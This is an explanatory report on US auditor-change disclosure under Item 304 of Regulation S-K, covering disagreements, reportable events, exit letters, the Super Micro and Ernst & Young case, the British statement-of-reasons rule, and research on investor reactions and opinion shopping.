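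The PCAOB has since returned to the subject in a more modest form. Its new leaders asked for comments on it in June 2026 and updated their agenda around the start of October, according to *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking* (Bramwell, 2026). The PCAOB now lists legal violations among its current projects. It is considering a "scalable, risk-based" revision of AS 2405 that would also align the standard with Section 10A, and its staff are still working out a project plan.

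## What a company must disclose when its auditor is dismissed or resigns

The SEC keeps Section 10A notices confidential, and a dispute that the auditor reports to the audit committee under AS 1301 normally stays private, so investors are most likely to learn of a dispute when the auditor leaves. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of company filings outside the financial statements, requires the company to disclose certain disagreements with its former auditor and to ask the auditor whether it agrees with the company's account. A chief financial officer who wants to replace a stubborn auditor therefore has to consider that their disagreement may become public.

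### How the rule developed

In 1971 the SEC first required companies to report a change of auditor. A company had to report the change on Form 8-K, the form for reporting significant events, describe recent disagreements, and ask the departing auditor for a letter saying whether it agreed. In December 1974 the SEC expanded these requirements, partly to discourage companies from changing auditors to get more favourable accounting. From 1978 a company also had to state whether its audit committee had recommended or approved the change.

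These rules left two gaps. An executive could ask another firm how it would treat a transaction and then hire that firm without investors learning of the conversation. A company could also truthfully report no disagreement if the auditor had raised a serious doubt but left before management took a position. In the mid-1980s, members of Congress and the Treadway Commission criticized the first practice, known as opinion shopping.

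The SEC's amendments of April 1988 addressed both gaps. They required companies to disclose certain consultations with the incoming auditor, as well as serious concerns, called reportable events, that the old auditor had raised, even if nobody disputed them. The SEC shortened the deadlines in March 1989, and in 2004 it cut the Form 8-K deadline from five business days to four.

The copy of Item 304 in Chan Robles, an online law library, lists no amendment after March 1989. The item is still in the current Code of Federal Regulations under the same heading, according to CustomsMobile's *Subpart 229.300—Financial Information*, which dates the latest revision of that part of the code to January 2026.

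### The first four business days

Suppose the appliance maker's finance chief and auditor argued over the warranty reserve in February 2026, before the company filed its 2025 accounts, and the audit committee dismisses the auditor on Monday 14 September. The company must report the dismissal under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K by Friday 18 September. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a checklist from the law firm Cooley, says there are no exceptions, even if the annual report is due a few days later. SEC staff guidance (2008) confirms that reporting the change in a quarterly or annual report is not enough.

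The company must give the date and state whether the auditor was dismissed, resigned or declined to stand for re-election. Cooley advises companies to use these terms and avoid phrases such as "parted ways", which hide who ended the relationship. Item 304 does not require a reason, so the appliance maker could write that it wanted a lower fee or give no explanation.

The company must then describe any adverse opinion, disclaimer or qualification in the auditor's reports for the past two years. Few companies have one, because the SEC staff's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) treats an annual report that contains one as substantially deficient and late. But Item 304 also covers reports that the auditor modified because of an uncertainty, such as a going-concern warning. The SEC accepts reports with these warnings, and Cooley reminds companies to disclose them.

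The company must also state whether its audit committee recommended or approved the change. This disclosure was more informative before 2002, because a listed company that answered "no" today would be admitting to a breach of the listing rules. A "yes" shows that the committee approved the change but not who proposed it.

The same duties apply if the company loses the auditor of a significant subsidiary on whose work the main auditor expressly relied. Cooley points out that they also apply if the new auditor belongs to the same international network as the old one but is a separate legal entity. They do not apply when a partner is replaced within the same firm, so Enron could have Carl Bass removed from its work without filing anything.

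### What Item 304 means by a disagreement

The next disclosure, about disagreements, is the most important. Item 304 covers differences of opinion about accounting principles or practices, disclosure in the financial statements, and the scope or procedure of the audit. A difference counts only if the auditor would have referred to the matter in its report had it not been resolved to the auditor's satisfaction.

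In most cases the auditor gave a clean opinion, so the company must judge what the auditor would have written if management had refused to change its position. The SEC's instructions tell companies to interpret "disagreement" broadly and say that there need not have been an argument, "merely a difference of opinion". A company may therefore have to disclose a polite exchange, but not a heated argument over a trivial sum.

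Companies must disclose disagreements with the auditor even if they were resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. Otherwise Item 304 would cover few disagreements, because most auditors who finish an audit have settled their disputes with the company. Cooley's checklist describes the definition as including any "unresolved" difference that might have affected the report, but a company that relied on that word alone would omit most of what the SEC requires.

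The difference must also have arisen at the decision-making level, between the people responsible for presenting the company's accounts and those responsible for issuing the audit report. A company does not have to disclose a disagreement between a junior auditor and an accounts clerk over an invoice. The auditor need not have put its view in writing, since an oral statement by the partner in charge, even over the telephone, is generally enough.

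Item 304, much like AS 1301, makes an exception for early differences between a company and its auditor if additional facts fully resolve them.

The company must look back over its two most recent fiscal years and the period since, which SEC staff say ends on the date of the auditor's departure. For the appliance maker, that means the start of 2024 to 14 September 2026, which includes the February dispute. If it kept its auditor until January 2029, it would only have to look back to the start of 2027, and the dispute would fall outside the period. An executive willing to wait nearly three years can therefore avoid the disclosure, though a dismissal after so long would be weak retaliation.

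For each disagreement, the company must describe the subject and say whether the audit committee or the board discussed it with the former auditor. It must also say whether it has allowed the former auditor to fully answer the new auditor's questions about the disagreement. Cooley says that if there were no disagreements, the company should state this plainly.

### The four reportable events

An auditor may have serious doubts that management does not dispute. Management might agree that the company's controls are poor, for instance, and simply do nothing about them. The company must disclose four such concerns, with the same details as for a disagreement, if they arose during the same period:

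- The auditor advised the company that it lacks the internal controls it needs to produce reliable financial statements.
- The auditor advised that it can no longer rely on what management tells it, or is unwilling to be associated with management's financial statements.
- The auditor advised that it needed to expand the audit significantly, or had come across information that might undermine the accounts or its trust in management if it investigated further, and it then did not do the extra work, because it had left or for any other reason.
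- The auditor advised that it had concluded that some information materially affects the reliability of past or coming accounts, and the company had not resolved the issue to its satisfaction by the time it left.

The third event is meant for a company that removes its auditor before the auditor can finish investigating a possible problem. Suppose the appliance maker's auditor had found a box of unrecorded customer complaints and told the finance chief that it needed three more weeks to examine them. If the company dismissed the auditor the next day, there would be no disagreement to report, because nobody would know whether the reserve was wrong. The company would still have to disclose that the auditor wanted to investigate but could not. The fourth event applies when the auditor has already reached a conclusion.

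Cooley equates the first event with a "material weakness", a fault in the controls serious enough that they might fail to prevent or catch a material error. It is less sure whether a "significant deficiency", the next grade down, also qualifies, and advises companies to be cautious. The auditor's choice between these labels can therefore determine whether investors learn of a control problem when the auditor leaves, so a company that expects to change auditors has a reason to argue for the milder one.

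A company with no reportable events does not have to say so, according to Cooley. Investors must then infer from its silence that the auditor raised none of these concerns.

### The exit letter

These disclosures are the company's own account, and managers who wanted the auditor gone may have drafted them, so Item 304 lets the auditor respond. The company must send the auditor a copy no later than the day it files them and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees and, if not, where it disagrees. The company files this exit letter publicly as an exhibit.

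If the letter is not ready in time, the company must ask the auditor to provide it as promptly as possible so that the company can file it within ten business days of the original filing. For the appliance maker, that deadline would be Friday 2 October. The company must also file the letter within two business days of receiving it, so a letter that arrived on Tuesday 22 September would be due by Thursday 24 September. The auditor may first send an interim letter describing particular concerns, which the company must also file within two business days of receiving it.

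The auditor's letter can be one sentence saying that it agrees with the company's statements, or that it has no basis to agree or disagree with some of them, without giving its own account of the relationship. A firm may worry that complaining in public will lead its former client to sue or hurt its standing with other clients. But endorsing a false statement is also risky, because the SEC receives the letter. Item 304 requires the company to request the letter but does not itself require the auditor to write one. Cooley says the company should disclose a refusal.

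An auditor's earlier report to the SEC about illegal acts does not satisfy the requirement for an exit letter, under the rule that governs those reports, which FindLaw reproduces. Without this provision, an auditor could have reported the illegal acts to the SEC without informing investors.

The company must usually repeat its disclosure in its proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before they vote. Cooley advises doing so for at least two years. If the auditor finds this version incorrect or incomplete, it can have its own statement included, ordinarily in no more than 200 words.

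### The incoming auditor

The hiring of a new auditor is a separate event under Form 8-K, with its own disclosures. The company must report whether it consulted the new firm during its two most recent fiscal years or the period since, before hiring it. Item 304 covers two kinds of consultation:

1. The company asked how accounting principles apply to a specified transaction, or what kind of audit opinion it might receive. This counts only if the firm provided a written report, or gave oral advice that it concluded was an important factor in the company's decision.
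2. The company asked about a matter that was the subject of a disagreement or reportable event with the old auditor. Here any consultation counts, however informal.

The company must identify the issues on which it consulted the new firm, describe the firm's views, file any that were in writing, and say whether it also consulted the former auditor on those issues. It must ask the new firm to review the disclosure before filing and give the firm the chance to write its own letter to the SEC.

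An executive can still shop for opinions without the company having to disclose it. If three firms give unwelcome answers and the company hires a fourth, Item 304 requires no disclosure about the first three. It also does not obviously cover a general conversation about how cautious a firm tends to be on warranty estimates, unless they discuss a specified transaction, a likely opinion or an existing dispute. Both omissions are understandable, since companies have honest reasons to seek advice, but a firm that wants the audit work can convey a good deal about its approach in general terms.

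Under PCAOB standard AS 2610, the new auditor must question the old auditor before finally accepting the work. It must ask about management's integrity, disagreements over accounting or auditing, what the old auditor told the audit committee about fraud, illegal acts and control problems, and why the old auditor thinks the company is changing firms. Confidentiality rules prevent the old auditor from answering without the company's permission. If the company refuses or limits permission, the new auditor must ask why and consider whether to take the client.

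The old auditor should answer a prospective auditor's questions promptly and fully, but it may limit its answers in unusual circumstances, such as threatened litigation, if it says it is doing so. These conversations are private, so the old auditor can be franker than in its exit letter. But an accounting firm that wants a new client may give the answers little weight. Item 304 puts a little pressure on companies to let the old auditor speak freely, because they must disclose and explain any restriction on what it may say about a disagreement or reportable event.

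A company that had a disagreement or reportable event with its old auditor may have one last duty, under paragraph (b) of Item 304. If a similar, material transaction or event occurs in the year of the change or the year after, and the company accounts for it differently from the way the old auditor apparently would have required, the company must state how the old auditor's method would have affected its accounts. Under the SEC's manual, the company must do this even if it has already disclosed the disagreement. The duty does not apply if a later accounting standard rules out the old auditor's method.

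Paragraph (b) is the part of Item 304 that addresses opinion shopping most directly, because a company that changed auditors to avoid reporting a number must still disclose it. Its weakness is that the number depends on what the former auditor "apparently" would have required, and the company can decide that without asking the auditor.

### The warranty dispute after a dismissal

The appliance maker's dispute concerned $8 million, more than the auditor's $5 million threshold for a material error. It ended in a compromise and a clean opinion. AS 1301 required the auditor to tell the audit committee about the dispute in February.

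Item 304 sets a higher threshold, but this dispute passes it. If management had refused to raise the warranty reserve, the accounts would have been materially wrong and the auditor would have had to say so in its report. The dispute also took place at the decision-making level, because it was between the finance chief and the partner in charge. The company must therefore describe it in September, even though the auditor was satisfied with the outcome. Item 304 does not expressly require amounts, so the company could write that the two sides differed over the reserve and that it raised the reserve to the auditor's satisfaction. If it wrote that there were no disagreements, it would contradict what its own audit committee had heard.

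Small changes in the facts separate the two definitions.

| What happened over the reserve | Does the auditor tell the committee under AS 1301? | Does the company disclose a disagreement under Item 304? |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million gap, settled by compromise | Yes | Yes |
| $4 million gap, settled by compromise | Yes, if it could be significant alone or with other disputes | No, unless other errors would have made the total material |
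| $8 million gap, closed by new test results | No | No |
| $8 million gap, settled by an audit manager and the controller's deputy before the partner or finance chief heard of it | Possibly | Probably not |

In the second row, a company could have had half a dozen such disagreements in a year, each over an amount that would not have changed the audit report. The audit committee should know from the auditor that management often disagrees with it, but the company would accurately report no disagreements in its filing to investors.

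Now suppose that for 2026 the new auditor accepts a reserve of $40 million, but the old auditor's reading of the failure rates would have required at least $49 million. Under paragraph (b), the company would have to report that its profit would have been $9 million lower under the old auditor's approach. To avoid this, the company could argue that the paragraph refers to the "method" the former auditor would have required, and that this word fits a choice between accounting rules better than an estimate. It could also say that it has new repair data the old auditor would have accepted, which the old auditor could hardly contradict without access to the data.

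### Ernst & Young's resignation from Super Micro

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a California server maker. Ernst & Young (EY) took over as its auditor in March 2023 and resigned during its first audit of the company, which covered the year to 30 June 2024.

In late July 2024 EY told Supermicro's audit committee that it was concerned about governance, internal controls and the completeness of the company's communications to EY. It also warned that the annual report might be late, according to a company filing quoted in TipRanks' *Supermicro plunges after Ernst & Young resigns as registered public accountant*. The board formed a special committee to investigate. Its only member was Susie Giordano, a lawyer who joined the board in August to lead the work. Investors learned on 30 August that the board had set up the committee in response to information brought to the audit committee, but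 the company did not tell them that EY was thinking of leaving.

The special committee gave EY and the board its interim findings on 2 October. EY said the additional information raised questions about the company's commitment to integrity and ethical values, whether the board and its audit committee could act independently of the chief executive, and whether EY could rely on what some managers and the audit committee told it. EY resigned on 24 October.

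Super Micro filed its Form 8-K on 30 October, the fourth business day after EY resigned. The filing quoted part of EY's resignation letter, in which EY said that information it had recently received meant it could no longer trust what management and the audit committee told it. EY also said it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* called the language remarkably strong. Most of that language follows Item 304's second reportable event almost word for word, but EY added the audit committee, which the SEC's list does not mention.

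That addition shows why disclosure on departure matters to the other supports. The SEC's theory is that an auditor who distrusts management can turn to independent directors. EY had done so and came to doubt the directors as well. Item 304 required disclosure whether or not the directors supported EY, although the company still drafted the filing. Super Micro's shares fell 33 percent on the day of the disclosure, according to the Associated Press story *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*, published by ABC News.

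Super Micro Computer did not report a classic disagreement with EY. It said that, apart from what the filing described, there had been no disagreements or reportable events, and it repeated this statement in its *Form 10-Q* for the September quarter. The definition of a disagreement is hard to apply to an unfinished first audit, since EY had not issued any report in which it might have mentioned a dispute. If the SEC had not added reportable events to the disclosure requirements in 1988, the company would have had a better argument for disclosing only the resignation.

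Super Micro replied in the same filing that it disagreed with EY's decision because the special committee had not finished its review. It later added that many audit procedures had been incomplete. The company also said in the filing, as quoted in TipRanks' *Supermicro doesn't see restatement of quarterly reports for FY24*, that it expected no restatement and had authorised EY to answer the next auditor's questions. EY's exit letter agreed with only certain parts of the company's account, according to a post on the investor platform Longport. EY did not necessarily dispute the rest, since auditors commonly decline to comment on statements they cannot check.

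On 18 November, 25 days after the resignation, the audit committee hired BDO. Two weeks later the company published the special committee's conclusions in Super Micro Computer's *Form 8-K* (2024). The review took lawyers more than 9,000 hours and forensic accountants more than 2,500, and included interviews with 68 witnesses. The special committee said that the evidence raised no substantial concerns about the integrity of senior management or the audit committee, and that the facts did not support EY's resignation or EY's conclusions. It examined 52 sales, including two that EY identified, and did not disagree with how the company accounted for any of them.

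Yet the same document gives some support to one of EY's complaints. The company had rehired nine people who resigned after an earlier investigation into its sales practices, and it had not always told the audit committee or the auditor promptly. In June 2024 it signed a consulting agreement with its former chief financial officer, one of those who had resigned, without first informing EY. Learning of the agreement afterwards would have given EY reason to doubt that it was being told everything. The special committee attributed the lapses mainly to the current chief financial officer, who was also the compliance chief, and found no bad faith. It recommended hiring a new chief financial officer and separating the two jobs, and the board agreed.

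The review is not an impartial verdict on EY, because the board that EY distrusted chose the special committee's only member and the company paid for the work. However, Supermicro (2025) filed its late reports on 25 February 2025, the last day Nasdaq had allowed, without restating any earlier figures. In the published passages, EY had not alleged that any figure was wrong. It had said that it could not trust the people supplying the figures, and accurate accounts do not show whether that distrust was justified.

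In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected to the company with conspiring to divert advanced American AI technology to China, according to National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026). They did not charge the company, which began a second independent investigation in April. The 2024 review had examined 11 export transactions that EY noted and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the controls. It focused largely on possible shipments to Russia, so the charges do not show that its findings were wrong or that EY had foreseen the alleged diversion. The second investigation, now complete, found that no current senior executive had known of the diversion and found no evidence that it affected the published accounts, according to the company's statement in 聯合新聞網's *Supermicro宣布完成獨立調查以及出口合規機制的強化*, a Taiwanese news report.

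### The British statement of reasons

American investors saw only the passages of EY's resignation letter that the company chose to quote. Item 304 requires the company to publish the auditor's letter responding to its disclosure, but not the resignation letter. British law instead has the auditor write the first account of its departure.

Under section 519 of the Companies Act 2006, the departing auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer must always send the company a statement of its reasons for leaving. The statement must include any matters connected with the departure that the auditor thinks shareholders or creditors should know. An auditor that resigns sends the statement with its notice of resignation, and one that the company removes has 14 days to send it. Auditors of other companies have the same duty, with exceptions for routine departures. Failure to comply is a criminal offence,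 punishable by a fine.

The company then has 14 days to send the statement to its shareholders and others entitled to receive the accounts, or to ask a court to stop it. The court can do so if the auditor is using the statement to get needless publicity for defamatory matter. If the company does not go to court, the auditor sends a copy to Companies House, the public register. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, also receives one. An auditor that resigns and reports matters of concern can require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting to hear its explanation.

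British law also makes dismissal harder. Only the shareholders can remove an auditor before its term ends, and the auditor can have its written objections circulated to them first. The Act treats removal over a difference of opinion about accounting treatments or audit procedures as unfairly prejudicial to shareholders, which gives them grounds to go to court. An American audit committee can dismiss an auditor for that reason if it is willing to disclose the disagreement.

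The British duty has a looser test than Item 304. The auditor does not have to decide whether a dispute would have changed its report, and it can mention an evasive finance director or a string of small quarrels. But the Act does not list events that the auditor must address, as Item 304 does, or fix how much detail it must give, so an auditor that wants to avoid trouble can attribute its departure to a tender or to the fee. An American company must answer specific questions about disagreements, so a vague answer is easier to expose as false. A regulator could combine the two approaches. In 2008 an advisory committee to the US Treasury urged the SEC to make companies state the reason for every change of auditor, but Item 304 still does not require this.

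## What the disclosures reveal and how investors react

Companies that change auditors rarely tell investors about a dispute. Glass Lewis, a research firm for large investors, counted 2,514 auditor changes in 2003 and 2004, about one for every four U.S. public companies, according to *1 in 4 Companies Switch* (2005). Disagreements over accounting led to 27 of the changes in 2003 and 19 in 2004, less than 2 percent of the total. The most common reasons were that an accounting firm had given up public-company work because of new regulation, companies had merged, or the new firm was cheaper. Most of the companies were small, and 85 percent of those that switched in 2004 had revenue of $100 million or less.

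Reportable events, the serious concerns that Item 304 covers even when nobody disputes them, are more common. *Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events* (Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan, 2003) studied 1,264 auditor changes between 1993 and 1996 and found reportable events in 118 of them, about 9 percent. The research firm Audit Analytics found a similar share in 2004, according to Compliance Week. Of the 1,647 companies that had reported a change by 6 December, 152 also disclosed problems with internal controls. The auditor had resigned in 71 of those 152 cases, or 47 percent. Resignations had made up only 18 to 34 percent of all changes in the previous few years, so auditors seem more willing to resign when a company's controls are poor.

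Most companies that change auditors give no reason. In 2005 more than 1,400 companies changed auditors, and nearly three-quarters of the changes came without an explanation, according to Accounting Today's *Glass Lewis Makes Case for Upping Auditor-Swap Disclosures*. In 2006 about 70 percent of more than 1,300 changes were unexplained.

The counts of disputes are about twenty years old, although companies still change auditors often. They signed 210 new auditors in the first quarter of 2024, up from 157 the quarter before, according to Keohane's *Auditor Changes Roundup* (2024). An updated count should be easy to make, because Audit Analytics' database covers auditor changes since 2000 and records the issues reported, whether the auditor resigned, and whether it agreed with the company's account (*Understanding the Auditor Changes database*).

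### Auditor changes and restatements

Companies that make serious accounting errors are much more likely than others to have recently changed auditors. The PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) covers "Big R" restatements from 2005 to 2024. In these, a company corrects its past accounts and reports on Form 8-K that investors should no longer rely on them. On average, 29 percent of the companies that announced one had changed auditors in the year before. About 11 percent of public companies overall change auditors each year, and the rate stayed between 8 and 13 percent throughout the period.

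The 29 percent is the share of restating companies that had recently changed auditors, not the share of auditor changes that lead to a restatement. In a group of 1,000 companies, about 110 change auditors in a year and about 30 make a Big R restatement, and roughly 9 of those 30 have recently changed auditors. So about 8 percent of the companies that change auditors make a Big R restatement within a year, roughly three times the rate of about 2.4 percent among the rest. This is a rough calculation from twenty-year averages.

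Dan Goelzer, a former PCAOB member quoted in Dunshee's *Changing Auditors?* (2025), has an innocent explanation. A new auditor looks at the accounts afresh, has no reason to defend its predecessor's judgements, and may test more while it learns the business. On this view, changing auditors exposes old errors, which is good for investors. Alternatively, the company may have dismissed an auditor who was close to finding the error, and the new auditor found it anyway. The PCAOB's averages are consistent with both explanations. They also omit the worst case, in which a company finds a compliant new auditor and may not have to restate at all.

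### How share prices react

Researchers measure investors' reaction by the abnormal return, which is the difference between a company's share return around the filing and the return expected from movements in the wider market. Smith and Nichols (1982), in *A market test of investor reaction to disagreements*, found a significant negative reaction in the week that companies filed a Form 8-K disclosing a disagreement with the auditor. Earlier research had been inconclusive, and critics had questioned whether the disclosures were useful.

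Whisenant and colleagues did the same for reportable events. Companies that disclosed them had average abnormal returns of −2.75 percent over three days and −5.53 percent over seven. The result held after they controlled for resignations and disagreements disclosed at the same time. Investors reacted more strongly to doubts about the reliability of management or the accounts than to weak internal controls. In an extreme case of doubt about management, Super Micro's shares fell 33 percent after EY said it could no longer trust what managers told it.

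Investors also treat resignations as worse news than dismissals. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) reviews several studies of this. Wells and Loudder (1997) found that share prices fell when auditors resigned but did not fall after auditor changes in general. Griffin and Lont (2010) found that the fall after a resignation was especially large at companies with a history of securities lawsuits or a higher risk of bankruptcy. An auditor that resigns gives up a fee, so investors can reasonably infer that it saw a risk the fee did not cover.

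Lynch (2008) found that investors' reaction also depends on whether the company has a replacement auditor ready. When companies announced the old auditor's departure and the new one's appointment in a single Form 8-K, their shares showed no significant reaction. Companies that had not yet hired a new auditor when the old one left filed twice. Their shares had an abnormal return of −2.28 percent on the day of the first filing and recovered only slightly on the day of the second.

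| Departure announced with no successor named | Abnormal return on the day |
|---|---|
| Auditor resigned | −2.86 percent |
| Auditor declined to stand for re-election | −2.04 percent |
| Company dismissed the auditor | −1.06 percent |

Some investors probably know about trouble before the filing. *How do investors react to auditor resignations?* (2019) reports that share prices begin to fall about 60 days before a company announces a resignation and keep falling for at least 30 days afterwards. If so, measuring returns over three days misses much of the loss, though the earlier decline may also reflect bad results that made the auditor want to leave.

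An auditor change can also be good news. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2014), in *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements*, found that boards are more likely to dismiss the auditor after a severe restatement. Investors might welcome the replacement of a firm that missed a large error. This is one reason we can learn little from the average reaction to all auditor changes.

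These studies show that investors find the disclosures informative, but not that the rule protects auditors. Much of the fall in share price presumably reflects the underlying problem, such as executives whom the auditor does not trust. A finance chief who expects a 3 percent fall has a reason to keep the auditor, as the rule's supporters want, but an equally good reason to dismiss the auditor and disclose nothing.

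### What the timing of dismissals reveals

Companies label the vast majority of auditor changes as dismissals, which are harder to interpret than resignations. Jeffrey Burks of Notre Dame and Jennifer Stevens of Ohio University tested whether the company's disclosures or the date of the dismissal better predicted later trouble. Companies normally choose their auditor for the year soon after filing the previous year's accounts, so a company that dismisses its auditor in the autumn has usually changed its mind about a firm it chose a few months before.

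In a sample of about 1,400 auditor dismissals, those after the second fiscal quarter were roughly 40 percent more likely to be followed by a restatement, according to Roddel's *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* (2021). If 5 in 100 companies would otherwise have restated, for example, 7 would do so after a late dismissal. The risks of material weaknesses in internal controls and of delisting also generally rose the later in the year the dismissal came. Yet companies that dismissed their auditor late were no more likely to disclose disputes than those that did so early, and the disclosures did not help predict restatements or delistings once the researchers knew the date.

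An earlier version of the paper, based on nearly 4,000 dismissals, reported larger effects. According to Roddel's *Investors* (2017), it found that a dismissal after the second quarter doubled the odds of a restatement over the next two years and quadrupled the odds of a material weakness. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the sample and method, but in both versions the timing of the dismissal, but not the company's explanations, predicted restatements.

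Burks and Stevens' analyses point to growing, undisclosed conflicts between the company and the old auditor, according to the abstract Marsh reproduces in *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*. The analyses favor this explanation over the possibility that a firm taking over an audit late in the year misses more errors because it has less time to learn the business. Burks and Stevens inferred the conflicts from dates and later events because they could not see what the two sides had said to each other. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* (2019) supports the general pattern. It classes a change as planned if it falls between the audit report and the shareholders' meeting, and as abrupt otherwise. Abrupt changes were more strongly related to signs that the company was risky.

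These results can be reconciled with those of Whisenant and colleagues, who found that investors react to reportable events. A company that admits to poor controls gives investors bad news even if it never restates, and Burks and Stevens looked only at dismissals, where disclosed disputes are rare. The disclosures may be informative when companies make them, although investors can learn very little when companies disclose nothing.

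Individual cases suggest how companies keep their reasons for changing auditors hidden. Accounting Today's *Putting transparency where your auditor is* reports that the public waited seven years to learn why Computer Associates, a software company, had dismissed Ernst & Young. According to *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork*, Suffolk Bancorp, a bank that changed auditors around the time of its 2011 audit, disclosed a disagreement over how management calculated part of its allowance for bad loans but said this was not why it had dismissed the firm. Item 304 does not require a company to prove such a denial, and outsiders cannot check it.

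In *Is There Transparency In Auditor Change Disclosures?*, Calderon, Ofobike and Cheh examined a small sample of filings and found that companies used boilerplate language and took a "check-the-box approach" that gave little insight into their reasons for changing auditors. They concluded that neither auditors nor companies generally seemed to take the requirements seriously. The statements of reasons required in Britain may not reveal much more. Dunn and colleagues (1999) studied British auditors' resignation letters under an earlier version of the law and found that very few mentioned problems that shareholders or creditors should know about.

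### Evidence of opinion shopping

Opinion shopping is hard to detect from the audit opinions companies receive. Companies that receive better opinions after changing auditors may have improved their business, and those that receive worse ones may still have shopped successfully, since the old auditor might have been even harsher.

Clive Lennox, an accounting researcher, dealt with this by estimating the opinion that each company did not receive. His method, which he first applied to British companies in 2000, has three steps:

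1. He estimates from past audits how a company's circumstances affect its chance of an unfavourable opinion, both when it keeps its auditor and when it changes.
2. He uses the estimates to predict each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion from its present auditor and from a new one.
3. He tests whether companies tend to dismiss the auditor when the new firm's predicted opinion is more favourable.

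*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the method to American dismissals between 1996 and 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 percent of them. The dismissals attributed to opinion shopping came significantly later in the reporting period than the others, which fits what Burks and Stevens found with different data and a different method.

The 17 percent is far above the 2 percent of changes that Glass Lewis linked to accounting disagreements, but the two figures measure different things. Lennox's estimate depends on his predictions being right. A company could also change auditors for an innocent reason and happen to have a better expected opinion as a result. And a company may dismiss an auditor because it expects a going-concern warning, before the two have disagreed about anything, in which case it has no disagreement to disclose even if its motive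 is clear.

In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) applied Lennox's method to a long series of Spanish data. They found that companies shopped successfully for opinions by changing accounting firms, but found no evidence that they did so by changing partners within a firm. Earlier research in China had found successful shopping at the partner level. Whether companies can shop by changing partners matters for the American rule because Item 304 does not cover a change of partner.

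Companies do not always seek another opinion to hide something. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that moved between offices of the same accounting firm. Going-concern opinions improved after these moves, and the researchers thought the companies were mainly looking for expertise, since they tended to choose larger offices with specialist knowledge. Repeatedly changing firms is harder to defend. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor-Hopping Is Rare, but 13 Small Companies Defy the Trend* (2024) found 13 companies that had each hired and fired auditors more than seven times in a decade. Twelve of them traded over the counter, where the federal rule on independent audit committees does not apply.

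### Why companies disclose so few disagreements

Serious disputes may be uncommon, and most companies may change auditors to save money. The reasons Glass Lewis recorded for early dismissals support this explanation, but it does not account for why late dismissals so often precede restatements. Three other explanations are worth testing.

Disclosures may be rare because the rule works as a deterrent. A finance chief who knows that a dispute will become public if the auditor leaves may concede the point and keep the auditor. Item 304 also covers resolved disagreements, so the rule deters mainly by discouraging companies from dismissing the auditor afterwards. But if deterrence were the whole explanation, the dismissals that still happened should be mostly harmless, and Burks and Stevens' results suggest that many late ones are not.

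Companies may also conceal disputes, and auditors may let them. A departing auditor gains little by contradicting a former client in public. It can justify agreeing that there was no disagreement by reasoning that the dispute was preliminary or would not have changed its report. This explanation fits the evidence on timing better, but none of these studies compared the filings with the auditors' own records.

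The definition of a disagreement may also be too narrow. Suppose the appliance maker dismisses its auditor just after the auditor asks for the warranty data. If the auditor has not yet settled on a figure or told the company of any concern, the company has nothing to report except the dismissal. The higher rate of reportable events gives this explanation some support, because more companies had something to report once the SEC asked about concerns that nobody had disputed. But the rate may also be higher because admitting to weak controls is less embarrassing than admitting to a quarrel with the auditor.

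To distinguish between these explanations, PCAOB inspectors could take a random sample of late dismissals and compare the Forms 8-K with the former auditors' working papers, which record what each auditor told the audit committee.

| Explanation | What the files of dismissed auditors would show | What the files of retained auditors would show |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Few serious disagreements | Disagreements that management conceded |
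| Concealment | Disagreements that met Item 304's definition but that the company did not disclose | No particular pattern |
| Narrow definition | Concerns and smaller disputes that fell outside Item 304 | No particular pattern |

More than one explanation could be right, and the sample would show how much each contributes. The sample would still miss disputes the auditor left out of its working papers. Inspectors could partly correct for this by interviewing the former audit partner and the committee chair separately. The PCAOB could publish the totals without naming companies.

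### Whether publicity makes auditors less candid

Critics of wider disclosure can argue that auditors and managers speak more freely when they expect their conversations to remain private. This argument is somewhat persuasive for Item 304, because all four reportable events depend on the auditor having advised the company of a problem. An auditor that wants to avoid a later public dispute might describe a serious fault in the controls as a lesser one, or raise a doubt so mildly that it would not count as advising the company. Managers might also be less willing to admit uncertainty to an auditor who might later write to the SEC about them.

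But the auditor still has strong reasons to speak up. It must report disagreements to the audit committee, and PCAOB inspectors can check for a record that it did. If the accounts turn out to be false, evidence that it warned the company may be its best defence in court. Public disclosure is required only when the auditor leaves, so in most years a frank conversation carries no risk of publicity. An auditor may also speak more firmly if it knows that dismissing it would be awkward for the company.

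The share-price and opinion-shopping studies rely on public records, so they do not measure how candid auditors are with audit committees. The closest evidence comes from interviews in which audit partners said some committees tried to limit the wording of critical audit matters. Those interviews show pressure on what auditors publish but reveal little about what auditors tell committees in private.

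The introduction of critical audit matters offers a better test of whether publicity reduces candour, because the requirement applied to large companies a year before most others. The PCAOB could compare what auditors told the audit committees of each group before and after the requirement took effect. If publicity does reduce candour, communications at the large companies should have become shorter or vaguer a year earlier than at the others. The test would have to allow for the pandemic, which disrupted audits in 2020 and gave auditors new problems to report.

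### The proposal to state reasons for every change

In 2008 the Treasury's Advisory Committee on the Auditing Profession recommended that the SEC close the largest gap in the rule by requiring companies to state the reason "in plain English" on Form 8-K every time they change auditors. The company would also say whether its audit committee agreed with the disclosure. It would then ask the former auditor to comment on the accuracy of the whole statement, including the reason, and publish any response.

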